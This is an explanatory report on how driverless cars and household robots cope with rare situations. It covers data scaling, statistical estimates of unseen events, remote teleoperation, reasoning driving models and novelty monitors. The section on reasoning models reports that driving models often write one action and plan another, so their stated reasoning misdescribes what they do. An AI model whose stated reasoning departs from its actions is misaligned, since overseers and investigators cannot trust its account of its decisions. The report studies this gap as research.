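A robot could finish 99% of its chores and still be unacceptable in a home if the other 1% includes leaving a hot pan within a child's reach. Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a household robot would have to handle. Figure counts any safety intervention as a failure, but it scores a robot that is about to fall on somebody the same as one that misses a single toy.

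Many household hazards come from combinations of ordinary things. A bottle of bleach that is fine in a cupboard becomes dangerous beside drinking glasses. A robot that recognises both the bottle and the glasses may still put them together because both belong on a shelf.

A robot will learn some of this indirectly from videos of people doing chores, since people usually pick up knives by the handle. But the videos contain few accidents and rarely show what a person decided not to do. If nobody in them leaves bleach beside the glasses, the robot gets no example of someone noticing and correcting that mistake. Pomerleau's van had the same problem learning from recordings of good driving. A model also trained on text may have learned that bleach is poisonous, but it still has to use that knowledge while moving the bottle.

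Manufacturers can avoid some hazards by limiting what the robot does, as robotaxi companies do with an operational design domain. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the American company 1X lets owners mark rooms that its humanoid, NEO, may not enter, and initially blocks the robot from cooking at all. These limits are reliable because the robot doesn't have to understand the reason for them. They also make the robot less useful, since it can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

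### NEO and its remote operators

NEO is one of the first humanoids on sale for private homes. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body to make contact with people safer. Early buyers pay $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with a refundable $200 deposit, according to Market Business News.

Orders for 1X's home robot are a poor guide to how many homes have one. 1X (2026) says that it sold its entire first-year production, over 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. Full-scale production began in April 2026, but the first robots from the factory went to the company's own laboratory and internal home tests. In autumn 2026, 1X's order page still gave 2026 as the start of American deliveries. Subscription deliveries will start later, and deliveries to other countries will start in 2027 at the earliest.

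The first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks on its own. For anything else, they can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The employee steers the robot's movements, which goes further than the remote assistance that robotaxis receive. The owner must let the operator in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control.

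The operator can supply the situational understanding the robot lacks, but only by looking around the owner's home. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that this doesn't hide the letters on the table. The sessions also give 1X training data from real homes, which it wants because every home is different. The company says owners can refuse to share data and still use the robot.

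In one of the first press trials of the NEO robot, a person chose its every movement, and it was still slow and unsteady. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Better judgement alone would not have fixed these problems, because a human was already supplying the judgement.

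## Can more data cover the rare situations?

More data will probably keep making robots and driverless cars better at rare situations, but it is unlikely to cover all of them in advance. New recordings mostly repeat what a developer already has, and some events are so rare that even a large fleet encounters them once or never. Developers can record in more varied places, generate missing images, or correct a model for one stretch of road. Each approach has improved test results, though several of the tests were small or open-loop.

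### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A company can't list the kinds of event missing from its recordings, but it can estimate how often it will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good developed, needs only the number of kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / events seen

If a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events and 200 of them were each the only one of their kind, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

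This works because any of the 1,000 events could have come last. For 200 of them, the other 999 include no event of the same kind, so each of those 200 would have been a surprise in last place. The next event is about as likely to be a surprise as the last one was.

The 20% is a share of future events, so the number of missing kinds could still be 500 or 50,000. It also depends on how people sort the events, since counting roadworks by day and by night as separate kinds would produce more kinds seen only once. And it holds only if future driving resembles past driving, so a company can't use data from Phoenix to estimate how often its cars will meet new kinds of events in a Detroit winter.

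More driving lowers the estimate, but slowly if the tail is long. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that each occur once in a million miles, 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million, and 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million. Each group then produces one event per thousand miles. A kind that occurs once in m miles is still missing after n miles with probability e^(−n/m), which gives these results:

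| Miles recorded | Share of unusual events that are still new |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 75% |
| 10 million | 42% |
| 100 million | 12% |

A billion miles would cover almost everything in this example, but only because it contains no kinds rarer than one in 100 million miles.

A car can handle a kind of event it has never seen, as the lorry with the fibreglass lobster shows. Waymo's cars, however, kept entering closed lanes after the company had studied such errors and updated the software, so recording an event doesn't guarantee that cars will handle it later.

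### What a clean record proves

A related calculation, the rule of three, applies to events that haven't happened at all. If crashes of some kind occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. After n miles without such a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that

rate < 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars did no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), a mailing-list post, quotes their estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

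A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Proving that the cars are slightly safer than people takes many more miles, because the comparison needs enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't demonstrate the cars' reliability before they went on sale, because doing so could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

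Fleets are now large enough to drive 275 million miles, and one of Waymo's safety comparisons already covered 170 million. Even if no one had died in those miles, the rule of three would only have given an upper bound of about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the 2016 figure for human drivers.

Software updates weaken the calculation, which assumes a constant death rate. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version covers 24 million miles, so if a version has no deaths, we can conclude only that its rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than eleven times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier mileage would be too strict, because most of a car's behaviour survives an update. But nobody can calculate from the mileage alone how much of it still counts, and an update can add new errors, as Waymo's did with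 school buses.

The rule of three gives more encouraging results for situations that engineers can stage. If a car passes 300 varied lane closures on a test track without a mistake, its error rate on closures like those is probably below 1%. But a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week could still drive into up to ten closed lanes a week, and real closures may differ from the staged ones.

### The curse of rarity

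Rare events are hard to learn from even after a fleet has recorded them. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this is because dangerous situations are rare and driving scenes can vary in a huge number of ways. Most recordings contain almost no information about these situations, and a car produces even fewer examples as it becomes safer.

Training improves a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. For each example, the training program calculates how changing each parameter would change the network's score. The average of these results, called the gradient, sets the direction of the next adjustment. With 512 examples in a batch, an event found in one example in a million appears about once in 2,000 batches, and the adjustments in between don't take it into account.

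Liu and Feng compare two ways to estimate the gradient. One uses every example, while the other sets the contribution of ordinary examples to zero. If ρ is the share of examples that show the dangerous event, then under their assumptions

variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the dangerous ones

When ρ is one in a million, using data from ordinary driving makes the estimate at least a million times as noisy. The 2024 article calls this growth exponential only because it measures rarity on a logarithmic scale. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, shows more plainly that the noise is inversely proportional to the event's frequency.

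The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that an example's effect on the network is equally large whether or not it is dangerous. Liu and Feng say that the second assumption holds approximately at the start of training, when the parameters are random. That assumption seems less realistic later, because a network that has mastered ordinary driving makes only small errors on it, so a strange scene should have a comparatively large effect. The million-fold figure therefore helps more to explain the problem than to measure it.

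Before engineers can train more on dangerous events, they have to find them. Existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. The 2022 preprint recommends including near misses as well as crashes, because the network also needs examples of drivers who avoided a crash. Even perfect selection can't add kinds of events that the recordings don't contain.

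### More rooms

For robots, the variety of demonstrations matters much more than the number. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports an unusually large test, with over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 runs on real robots. People collected the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which were easy to carry from place to place. The researchers trained separate policies for pouring water and for placing a computer mouse on its pad.

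Testers gave each run a score between 0 and 1, depending on how well the robot performed each step. The researchers found that the distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law:

1 − score = β · X^α, where α is negative

X is the number of training environments, each with its own object. Adding more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 32 environments, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per environment.

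They then tried this method on folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded in about 90% of attempts in eight new environments with new objects. Figure's large gain from pretraining on varied human videos also suggests that varied data helps, although its chores were longer.

The fitted relation also shows that the last few percent could require far more environments. For the task of putting a mouse on its pad, 32 environments gave a score of about 0.93, and the researchers predict that 0.99 would take 1,191. These two points imply an exponent of roughly −0.5, so each tenfold cut in the remaining error would need about 80 times as many environments. A score of 0.999 would take about 95,000.

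That extrapolation could easily be wrong. The curve was fitted to only six data points, which the researchers considered too few to fit a curve with a permanent floor. If there is such a floor, even 95,000 rooms might not be enough to reach 0.999. The prediction of 1,191 is also untested.

The result covers one task at a time in unfamiliar but ordinary places. A new office with a new mouse differs from the training data mainly in appearance and layout, so the change is mostly covariate shift. The robot never had to decide whether it should leave the mouse where it was.

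### More roads

Waymo's researchers found a similar pattern in driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models receive the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users, and predict how everyone will move over the next 11 seconds. The error in these predictions followed

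L(C) = a · C^b + L∞, where b is negative

C is the amount of computation used in training. The first term shrinks as C grows, while L∞ is a floor that more computation doesn't lower. The formula fit the data clearly better with the floor than without it.

Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor probably reflects the limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of each scene. If they are right, more varied recordings or richer sensor data could lower it. The floor might instead come from real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether the driver ahead will turn.

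The researchers also tested the models in a closed loop. After brief extra training to follow a route, the models drove for 30 seconds at a time in simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A model failed if it collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as computation increased, again towards a floor. This is better evidence than an open-loop score, though the researchers caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

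The best models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computation, but needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this may be because the recordings are mostly of uneventful driving, so a model must train on many of them to learn less common manoeuvres.

An overall failure rate, like a crash rate, can improve even if the system gets no better at handling rare situations. Waymo reduces this problem by selecting interesting scenes for its tests, but the published curve doesn't separate common kinds of events from rare ones.

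Even Waymo's dataset is too small to cover the rarest events well. It spans 5.6 million miles, while human drivers cause about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An event that occurs once in a million miles would appear only five or six times on average.

Other road users could supply more examples, because a car's sensors also record how surrounding drivers behave. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the Waymo car's own path and found that ten miles of driving observed in other vehicles helped as much as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. A fleet could learn from a lorry driver who handles a closed lane well. But all the observed vehicles were near a Waymo car, so the ratio may be different for recordings from elsewhere.

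### Filling in the missing cameras

Dashboard cameras have already recorded many rare events, but most driving models need views from several directions. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates the missing views. It estimates the car's path from the front video, then calculates where each additional camera would have been and what it would have pointed at. A video generator then produces the footage for each camera, using earlier front images and views it has already generated to keep the footage consistent.

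To find out whether this helps, the researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model, on different datasets. They then tested it on rare events in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D and renders new images as the car moves.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
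| Random drives and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

About 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 came from the random drives. The rare events with generated views added the remaining 0.032, compared with 0.048 for the same kind of data with real views. Generated views therefore gave about two thirds of the benefit of real ones, which is still useful because far more people have a dashboard camera than a set of six calibrated cameras.

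The collision figures are less certain. Liu and colleagues report testing 53 events, but the percentages for the fine-tuned models look like multiples of 1/18. If the table covers only 18 events, the fall from 11.1% to 0% means two fewer collisions.

Adding more rare events from a second source, Waymo's public recordings, again with generated side views, didn't raise the model's average score. The model got better with unusual vehicles but worse at complex intersections, where its score fell from 0.747 to 0.699. The original collection, from Nvidia, had 62 examples of workers or police directing traffic, while the Waymo collection had none. Nvidia's also had 671 examples of temporary routes and poorly marked junctions, compared with Waymo's 52. Adding data can therefore dilute the examples that matter for a particular kind of scene.

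OpenLongTail can't supply events that no camera has recorded. World models can generate the event as well as the view, for example by turning one sliding mattress into a thousand, on different streets and in different weather. This should help with covariate shift, but it doesn't change the share of unseen kinds of events unless somebody thinks of new kinds to generate. Somebody also has to supply the right action, because if the generated driver goes past a flagger in a snowstorm, the video can teach a car to do the same.

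### Repairing one stretch of road

Some failures happen repeatedly in the same place, so developers may not need a model that handles every construction zone. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting a driving model for one stretch of road at a time. Cars would upload recordings of difficult scenes to a server, which would calculate a correction and send it to other cars approaching that stretch.

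The correction is a soft prompt, a sequence of trained numbers fed to the model with the camera images and the instruction. The model's parameters don't change, so a correction for one junction can't damage its driving elsewhere. To train the prompt, the server first finds a direction in the model's internal representation that separates difficult moments from ordinary ones on the same road. It then trains the prompt to bring the planned path closer to the human driver's in difficult moments, while penalising changes to the representation of ordinary ones.

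Zhu and colleagues tested three driving models on 42 difficult stretches of road. The models' average distance from the human path over four seconds fell by 24% in difficult moments and didn't increase in ordinary ones. For ReCogDrive, the model that improved most, the distance fell from 2.13 to 1.43 metres. Written warnings such as "Construction zone ahead" didn't help, and for two of the models they increased the error by an average of 13%.

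In a smaller experiment on four stretches, using a separate prompt for each stretch reduced the error in difficult moments by 16.9%, compared with 9.8% for one prompt shared among all four. The shared prompt had four times as many difficult examples, so in this case matching the prompt to the stretch helped more than extra data.

The 24% probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Zhu and colleagues counted a moment as difficult only if the original model made an unusually large error on that part of the route. Some of those errors would shrink after almost any change, just as a student who does unusually badly on one exam will probably do better on the next. This effect can't explain the whole gain, because the written warnings brought no improvement on the same moments.

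The test was also open-loop, so it can't show whether the corrected cars would avoid a collision. With the correction, ReCogDrive's error was 32% higher in images edited to show rain and dusk, though still below the uncorrected model's error. Adding edited images to the training data removed this increase, but nobody tested the corrections in real rain.

Local repair suits a confusing junction that stays the same for years. It would help less with roadworks that appear overnight, because at least one car has to drive through them before the server has data to learn from, and the correction also needs an example of good driving there. It can't prepare a car for a police officer who could step into the road anywhere. A company could also route its cars around a dangerous closure.

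### Does scale win in the end?

People who expect scale to be enough can point out that a car doesn't need to see every kind of event. Good–Turing counts a mattress and a sofa on the road as two kinds of event, but a model that has learned to avoid large objects can handle both. Training on one kind of event may also help the model with many others. If so, the model has far fewer things to learn than there are kinds of event, and it could learn most of them within a few years from a fleet that provides half a million trips a week.

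The case against relying on more data is strongest where similar scenes require opposite actions. A car may learn to avoid furniture from a thousand examples of sofas, but those examples won't help it judge whether a line of cones closes its lane or the next one. Rare situations also change over time as cities introduce new road layouts, people buy new vehicles and companies update their software. And if error falls as a power law with the amount of data, each halving of the error requires more additional data than the one before, while the remaining failures become harder to find.

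The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much a model learns about one kind of event from examples of others. Fail2Drive suggests that models trained on a narrow set of scenarios learn too little about others, but it doesn't show what happens as the training data become more varied. A direct test would remove every example of certain kinds of event, such as police officers directing traffic, from a company's recordings and train models on increasing amounts of the rest. If closed-loop failures on the missing kinds fell as quickly as failures on familiar ones, more data would look much more promising as a way to cover rare situations. None of the scaling studies described here ran such a test.

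For now, the evidence supports collecting more varied data but not relying on it alone. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, while Waymo's models had 447,000 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since a learner driver already has many years of experience of streets, weather and other people. But even though most of that experience has nothing to do with driving, it helps a new driver understand why a police officer is standing in the road.

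## Do reasoning models handle unfamiliar situations better?

Models that reason in words before acting mostly plan better in rare driving scenes than older end-to-end models, but the written reasoning seems to contribute little. In tests on real recordings, the models often wrote down one action and planned another. When researchers removed the reasoning from four of the models, the models planned about as well as before.

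### Knowledge missing from the driving data

Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) hope that pretraining on images and text can give the models some of the general knowledge that people have before their first driving lesson, such as what a school bus is for. For example, a fleet may have no recordings of a flooded underpass, but the internet has many accounts of cars stalling in deep water.

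The robot model RT-2 (2023) was an early attempt to "transfer web knowledge to robotic control", in the words of its full title. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *SteerVLA* that fine-tuning a pretrained model to output actions can make it lose some of its earlier abilities, because predicting steering is so unlike the pretraining tasks. The model may also not use the knowledge it keeps if a shortcut, such as changing lanes for cones, is enough to fit the recordings.

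Many newer VLAs therefore write an explanation before they act. Their developers expect this to bring general knowledge into the decision.

### From camera images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA of this kind, the one that Liu and colleagues later fine-tuned on generated camera views. It plans a path in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
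2. A vision-language model writes a short explanation that links something visible to a driving decision, such as slowing down because a worker has stepped into the lane.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, generates 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves.
4. A motion formula converts these numbers into positions on the road.

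The action expert starts with random numbers and improves them in ten steps:

a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 · v(a(t), observations, explanation)

Here a is the list of accelerations and curvatures, t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the direction in which the network has learned to change the list. The explanation is only one input to v. If the images alone are enough to predict the human driver's path, the trained network may hardly use the explanation.

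NVIDIA's researchers found that explanations in existing datasets were often too vague to guide driving, such as advice to "be cautious". Some explanations mentioned events that happened after the driving decision, because the labellers had seen the whole video. To label data for Alpamayo-R1, people and AI models chose from 15 driving decisions, with at most one for speed and one for steering. One of the 15 covers stopping for red lights and school buses. The labellers could cite only causes that were already visible at the time of the decision.

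Reinforcement learning then trains the model with three rewards. The first is a grade from 0 to 5, which another reasoning model gives the explanation after comparing it with a reference. The second is higher for smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's. The third is 1 if the path matches the written decision in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.

According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in challenging cases than a version that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The company also reports that reinforcement learning improved agreement between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%.

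### One model to reason and another to steer

Gao and colleagues divided the work between two models. The first receives the front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a route instruction. It describes what nearby road users are doing, then writes a detailed command, such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction." The second model receives the image and this command, but not the reasoning behind it, and plans the car's path.

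Driving recordings don't include such commands, so the researchers had another AI model write them. For instance, it turned "the car is continuing straight" into a description of how the car accelerated, held its speed and drifted slightly right.

SteerVLA scored 90.71 on the simulated Bench2Drive routes, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo. Splitting the work accounted for 2.87 points of the gain, and more detailed commands and reasoning together added the other 1.90. On 11 scenarios that the researchers classed as long-tail, such as accidents and construction zones, SteerVLA beat SimLingo by 8.04 points.

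These scenarios are rare on real roads, but the simulator's training data include many of them, so the result is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar scenes. A test on Fail2Drive's shifted routes, where SimLingo did much worse, would be more informative.

### Scoring plans for rare scenes

The most direct evidence on rare scenes comes from KITScenes LongTail, a collection of a thousand real scenarios that Wagner and colleagues first published in March 2026 and later revised. They recorded the scenarios in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, and set aside 400 for testing. In each nine-second scenario, a model receives the first four seconds of the car's motion and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and plans the remaining five seconds. Some instructions are deliberately impossible to follow, for example because of oncoming traffic.

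The researchers score a plan by comparing it with several reference paths:

| Closest reference | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre, about 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of them | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

Scores in the top three categories are multiplied by how similar the two paths are. For example, a plan that has the wrong speed but a 75% similar path scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points.

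Two older end-to-end models, UniAD and DMAD, averaged 3.29 and 3.52. Three of the four driving models that reason did better, with OneVL scoring 3.91, Alpamayo 1.5 scoring 4.69 and Alpamayo 2 scoring 5.06. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. Some general-purpose models also beat the older driving models, although they had no special training in driving and received only one front image. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 4.18.

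This supports the hope that broad pretraining helps in rare scenes, but even Alpamayo 2 is far from reliable. Its median score was 3.5, the default for a plan that resembles none of the references. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in size and training data.

### Do the models follow their own reasoning?

To measure agreement between words and actions, Wagner and colleagues split each five-second plan into the first three seconds and the last two. In each part, they compare the written action with the planned one for both speed and steering, which gives four comparisons per scene.

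A small language model converts each written action into a vector z. A program then picks the standard action c, such as "decelerate slightly", whose reference vector μ_c points in the most similar direction:

ŷ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

Fixed rules classify the planned path. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, a path that ends less than half a metre to one side counts as straight.

The table gives each model's results. "Full agreement" is the share of scenes in which all four actions match. The last two columns show the results when the researchers used the written actions to produce the path.

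| Model | Score | Full agreement | Disagreements won by the written actions | Score using the written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 28.6% | 86.0% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39.1% | 80.0% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 15.9% | 46.2% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14.0% | 37.9% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50.3% | 75.8% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 43.5% | 67.9% | 4.55 |
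| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 2.7% | 79.8% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 38.9% | 60.5% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33.4% | 67.6% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 29.7% | 85.1% | 3.89 |

Full agreement ranged from about 3% to 50%, and the best planner, Alpamayo 2, reached only 14%. In one typical contradiction, a model writes that it will slow down and steer left because the right side of its lane is closed, then plans a straight path at the same speed. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese didn't solve the problem.

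Full agreement is a strict measure, because one mismatch among the four actions is enough to fail. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched. The comparison may also be unfair to the Alpamayo models, because the researchers asked the general-purpose models to state an action for each part of the plan but let the driving models reason in their usual way. If Alpamayo 2 learned from explanations like Alpamayo-R1's, which name only the next decision, its text may often leave out what the car will do in the last two seconds.

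### Which is better, the words or the path?

Wagner and colleagues took the actions the models had written in their text and fed them to a kinematic model, a set of equations that turns a command such as "decelerate slightly" into a path a car can follow. For eight of the ten models, these paths scored better on average than the ones the model had planned. The researchers conclude that most of these models have a good planner "trapped behind a bad decoder".

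Part of the improvement may come from the kinematic model, because the researchers tuned it on 500 other scenes from the same collection. A model that is bad at writing coordinates could gain from the smoother path even without choosing better manoeuvres. Running each model's planned actions through the same equations would separate the two effects.

The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose scores fell by almost 0.4 points. This could mean that they plan better than they reason, as Wagner and colleagues suggest. But the commands are also too coarse to describe a good path precisely. When the researchers reduced the expert's driving to these commands and ran them through the kinematic model, the resulting path scored only 5.93 out of 10, so the conversion lowers a strong planner's score more than a weak one's.

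### Removing and scrambling the reasoning

A more direct test is to remove the reasoning. Wagner and colleagues hid the written reasoning from the part of the two Alpamayo models that plans the path, and they stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating their reasoning.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
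| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |

Most of these changes are close to the normal variation between runs, so Alpamayo 2's lead over the older models can't come from the sentences it writes during the test. The lead may still come partly from learning to write them, since training on explanations can change how a model represents a scene. NVIDIA's comparison with a version that outputs only a path is some evidence for this.

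The researchers also made the Alpamayo models choose their words more and more randomly until the text was nonsense. One explanation started with "Slow for the" and then turned into fragments of code and Chinese characters. The planned paths got only moderately worse, probably because the path planner relies mainly on the images. In OneVL, a separate part of the network writes the text, so the words never reach the path planner.

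### Is the problem knowing or acting?

The main problem for most of the models tested seems to be failing to act on knowledge they have, rather than lacking it. Some failures on real roads are similar. In San Antonio, a Waymo car detected water that it might be unable to cross, then drove in slowly. A written warning about deep water would have helped only if it had changed the car's path.

SteerVLA and the kinematic model both try to close this gap by making the action depend on the words, but then the car also acts on mistakes in the reasoning. In Fail2Drive, SimLingo's commentary described vehicles that weren't there. Ling and colleagues found that SimLingo's text made driving worse on more routes than it improved.

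Written reasoning seems less useful for checking a car's decisions than Wagner and colleagues argue. They say it is more useful than people commonly assume because it often describes a better action than the one the car takes. But an investigator who wants to know why a car entered a closed lane learns little from a sentence recommending that it stop. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasons may differ from the process that produced the action.

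Their test was also open-loop, so it can't show how a car that followed its written reasoning would actually drive.

### How far a car travels while it thinks

NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds on a single graphics card, during which the same car would travel about 35 metres. The delay didn't affect its scores, because the simulator waited for each answer. Gao and colleagues hadn't tried to make SteerVLA faster and expect standard techniques to help.

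Splitting the work between a slow model and a fast one could reduce the danger. The slow model could update its command every few seconds while the fast one keeps steering and braking, although SteerVLA's steering model currently waits for a new command at every step. At 50 km/h, a flagger visible from 100 metres away leaves about seven seconds for reasoning, while a child who runs out from between parked cars leaves almost none.

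### Can a general model control a robot?

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT can also control a robot directly, without fine-tuning. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this for Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). The models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models issued one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands. When the models moved a robot arm step by step in simulated kitchen tasks, the best one succeeded in 5.5% of attempts.

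General models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA already trained to move the arm. They could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the general models supervising it. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overruled it too often. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. General knowledge may therefore help most in situations the trained policy can't handle, but the supervisor has to recognise them.

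Extra reasoning made little difference in most of the tests, and knowing where things were helped more. Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image to identify objects and measure their distance.

Trials with a real four-legged robot also showed poor spatial judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin but concluded it was out of the way because it appeared left of a mark in the centre of the image. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door, and the robot charged at the door until somebody stopped it.

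These tests predate the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. The Hindustan Times reports that Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm, although OpenAI didn't design it for the physical world. That is impressive, but the model can take its time because the canvas stays still while it thinks. The article gives no success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use and science, but not robotics, among the fields in which the company considers the model state-of-the-art.

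Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that the old limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as Astra and Anthropic's Fable. He expects the main change to be how quickly robots become intelligent, since one cloud model could control any internet-connected robot. But he writes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that slow responses and lower reliability matter most where safety is at stake.

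### Language or world models?

Sceptics doubt that a model built on language is the right foundation. Isola cites Fei-Fei Li for the objection that such models have poor spatial intelligence, and Yann LeCun for the objection that they lack a strong understanding of causes and physics. An alternative is to let a planner try out several actions in a learned world model and choose the one with the best predicted result:

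a\* = argmin_a C(predicted future after a)

C is a cost, which is high for a collision, for example. This method doesn't have to describe the scene in a sentence. A sentence such as "Slow for the flagger" leaves out how far away the flagger is and how fast the lorry behind is approaching. Berman and colleagues found some evidence that words lose useful detail. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, newer models did slightly worse, although older ones did better.

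World models also generally perform poorly outside their training data. Epona, the only driving world model that Wagner and colleagues tested, scored 2.74, below the older end-to-end models and all four driving models that reason, though one model is weak evidence against a whole approach.

Developers can use reasoning models and world models together. Wayve and Waymo already use world models to train their cars for strange situations, and a reasoning model could generate possible actions to test in a world model.

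A world model also needs a source of rules. It might correctly predict that a car could push through a row of cones without damage. To make the car stop, the cost C has to include a penalty for entering a closed lane, which can't be derived from physics.

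## Can a machine tell that it does not understand, and what can it do then?

Software can often detect that a scene is unfamiliar or that a task is going wrong, but it misses many failures and raises many false alarms. Even after a correct alarm, the machine must choose between slowing down, stopping and requesting human help, and any of these can be a mistake. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested help at once that some blocked traffic, and one delayed an ambulance.

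### Three signs of unfamiliar input

The simplest sign that a model does not understand a situation is low confidence. A model that chooses among actions gives each one a probability, so engineers could trigger an alarm when even the most likely action has a low probability. But training makes these probabilities reliable only in situations like those in the training data. In other situations, a model that relies on a shortcut may give the wrong action a probability of 99%.

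Another sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree where the data settle the answer and to differ where they have to extrapolate. If K networks propose steering angles a₁ to a_K with an average of ā, their disagreement is

(1/K) · Σ (a_k − ā)²

Ensembles cost more computation, and they fail when all the networks have learned the same shortcut, because they then agree on the same mistake.

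A monitor can also measure how far a scene is from anything recorded before. A network turns each scene into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The monitor stores the vectors e_i from ordinary operation and gives a new scene e the score

s(e) = −max cos(e, e_i)

where cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A high score means that nothing in the store resembles the new scene. Engineers might set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes fall below it. The score measures novelty, which isn't the same as danger.

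### Traffic lights on a lorry

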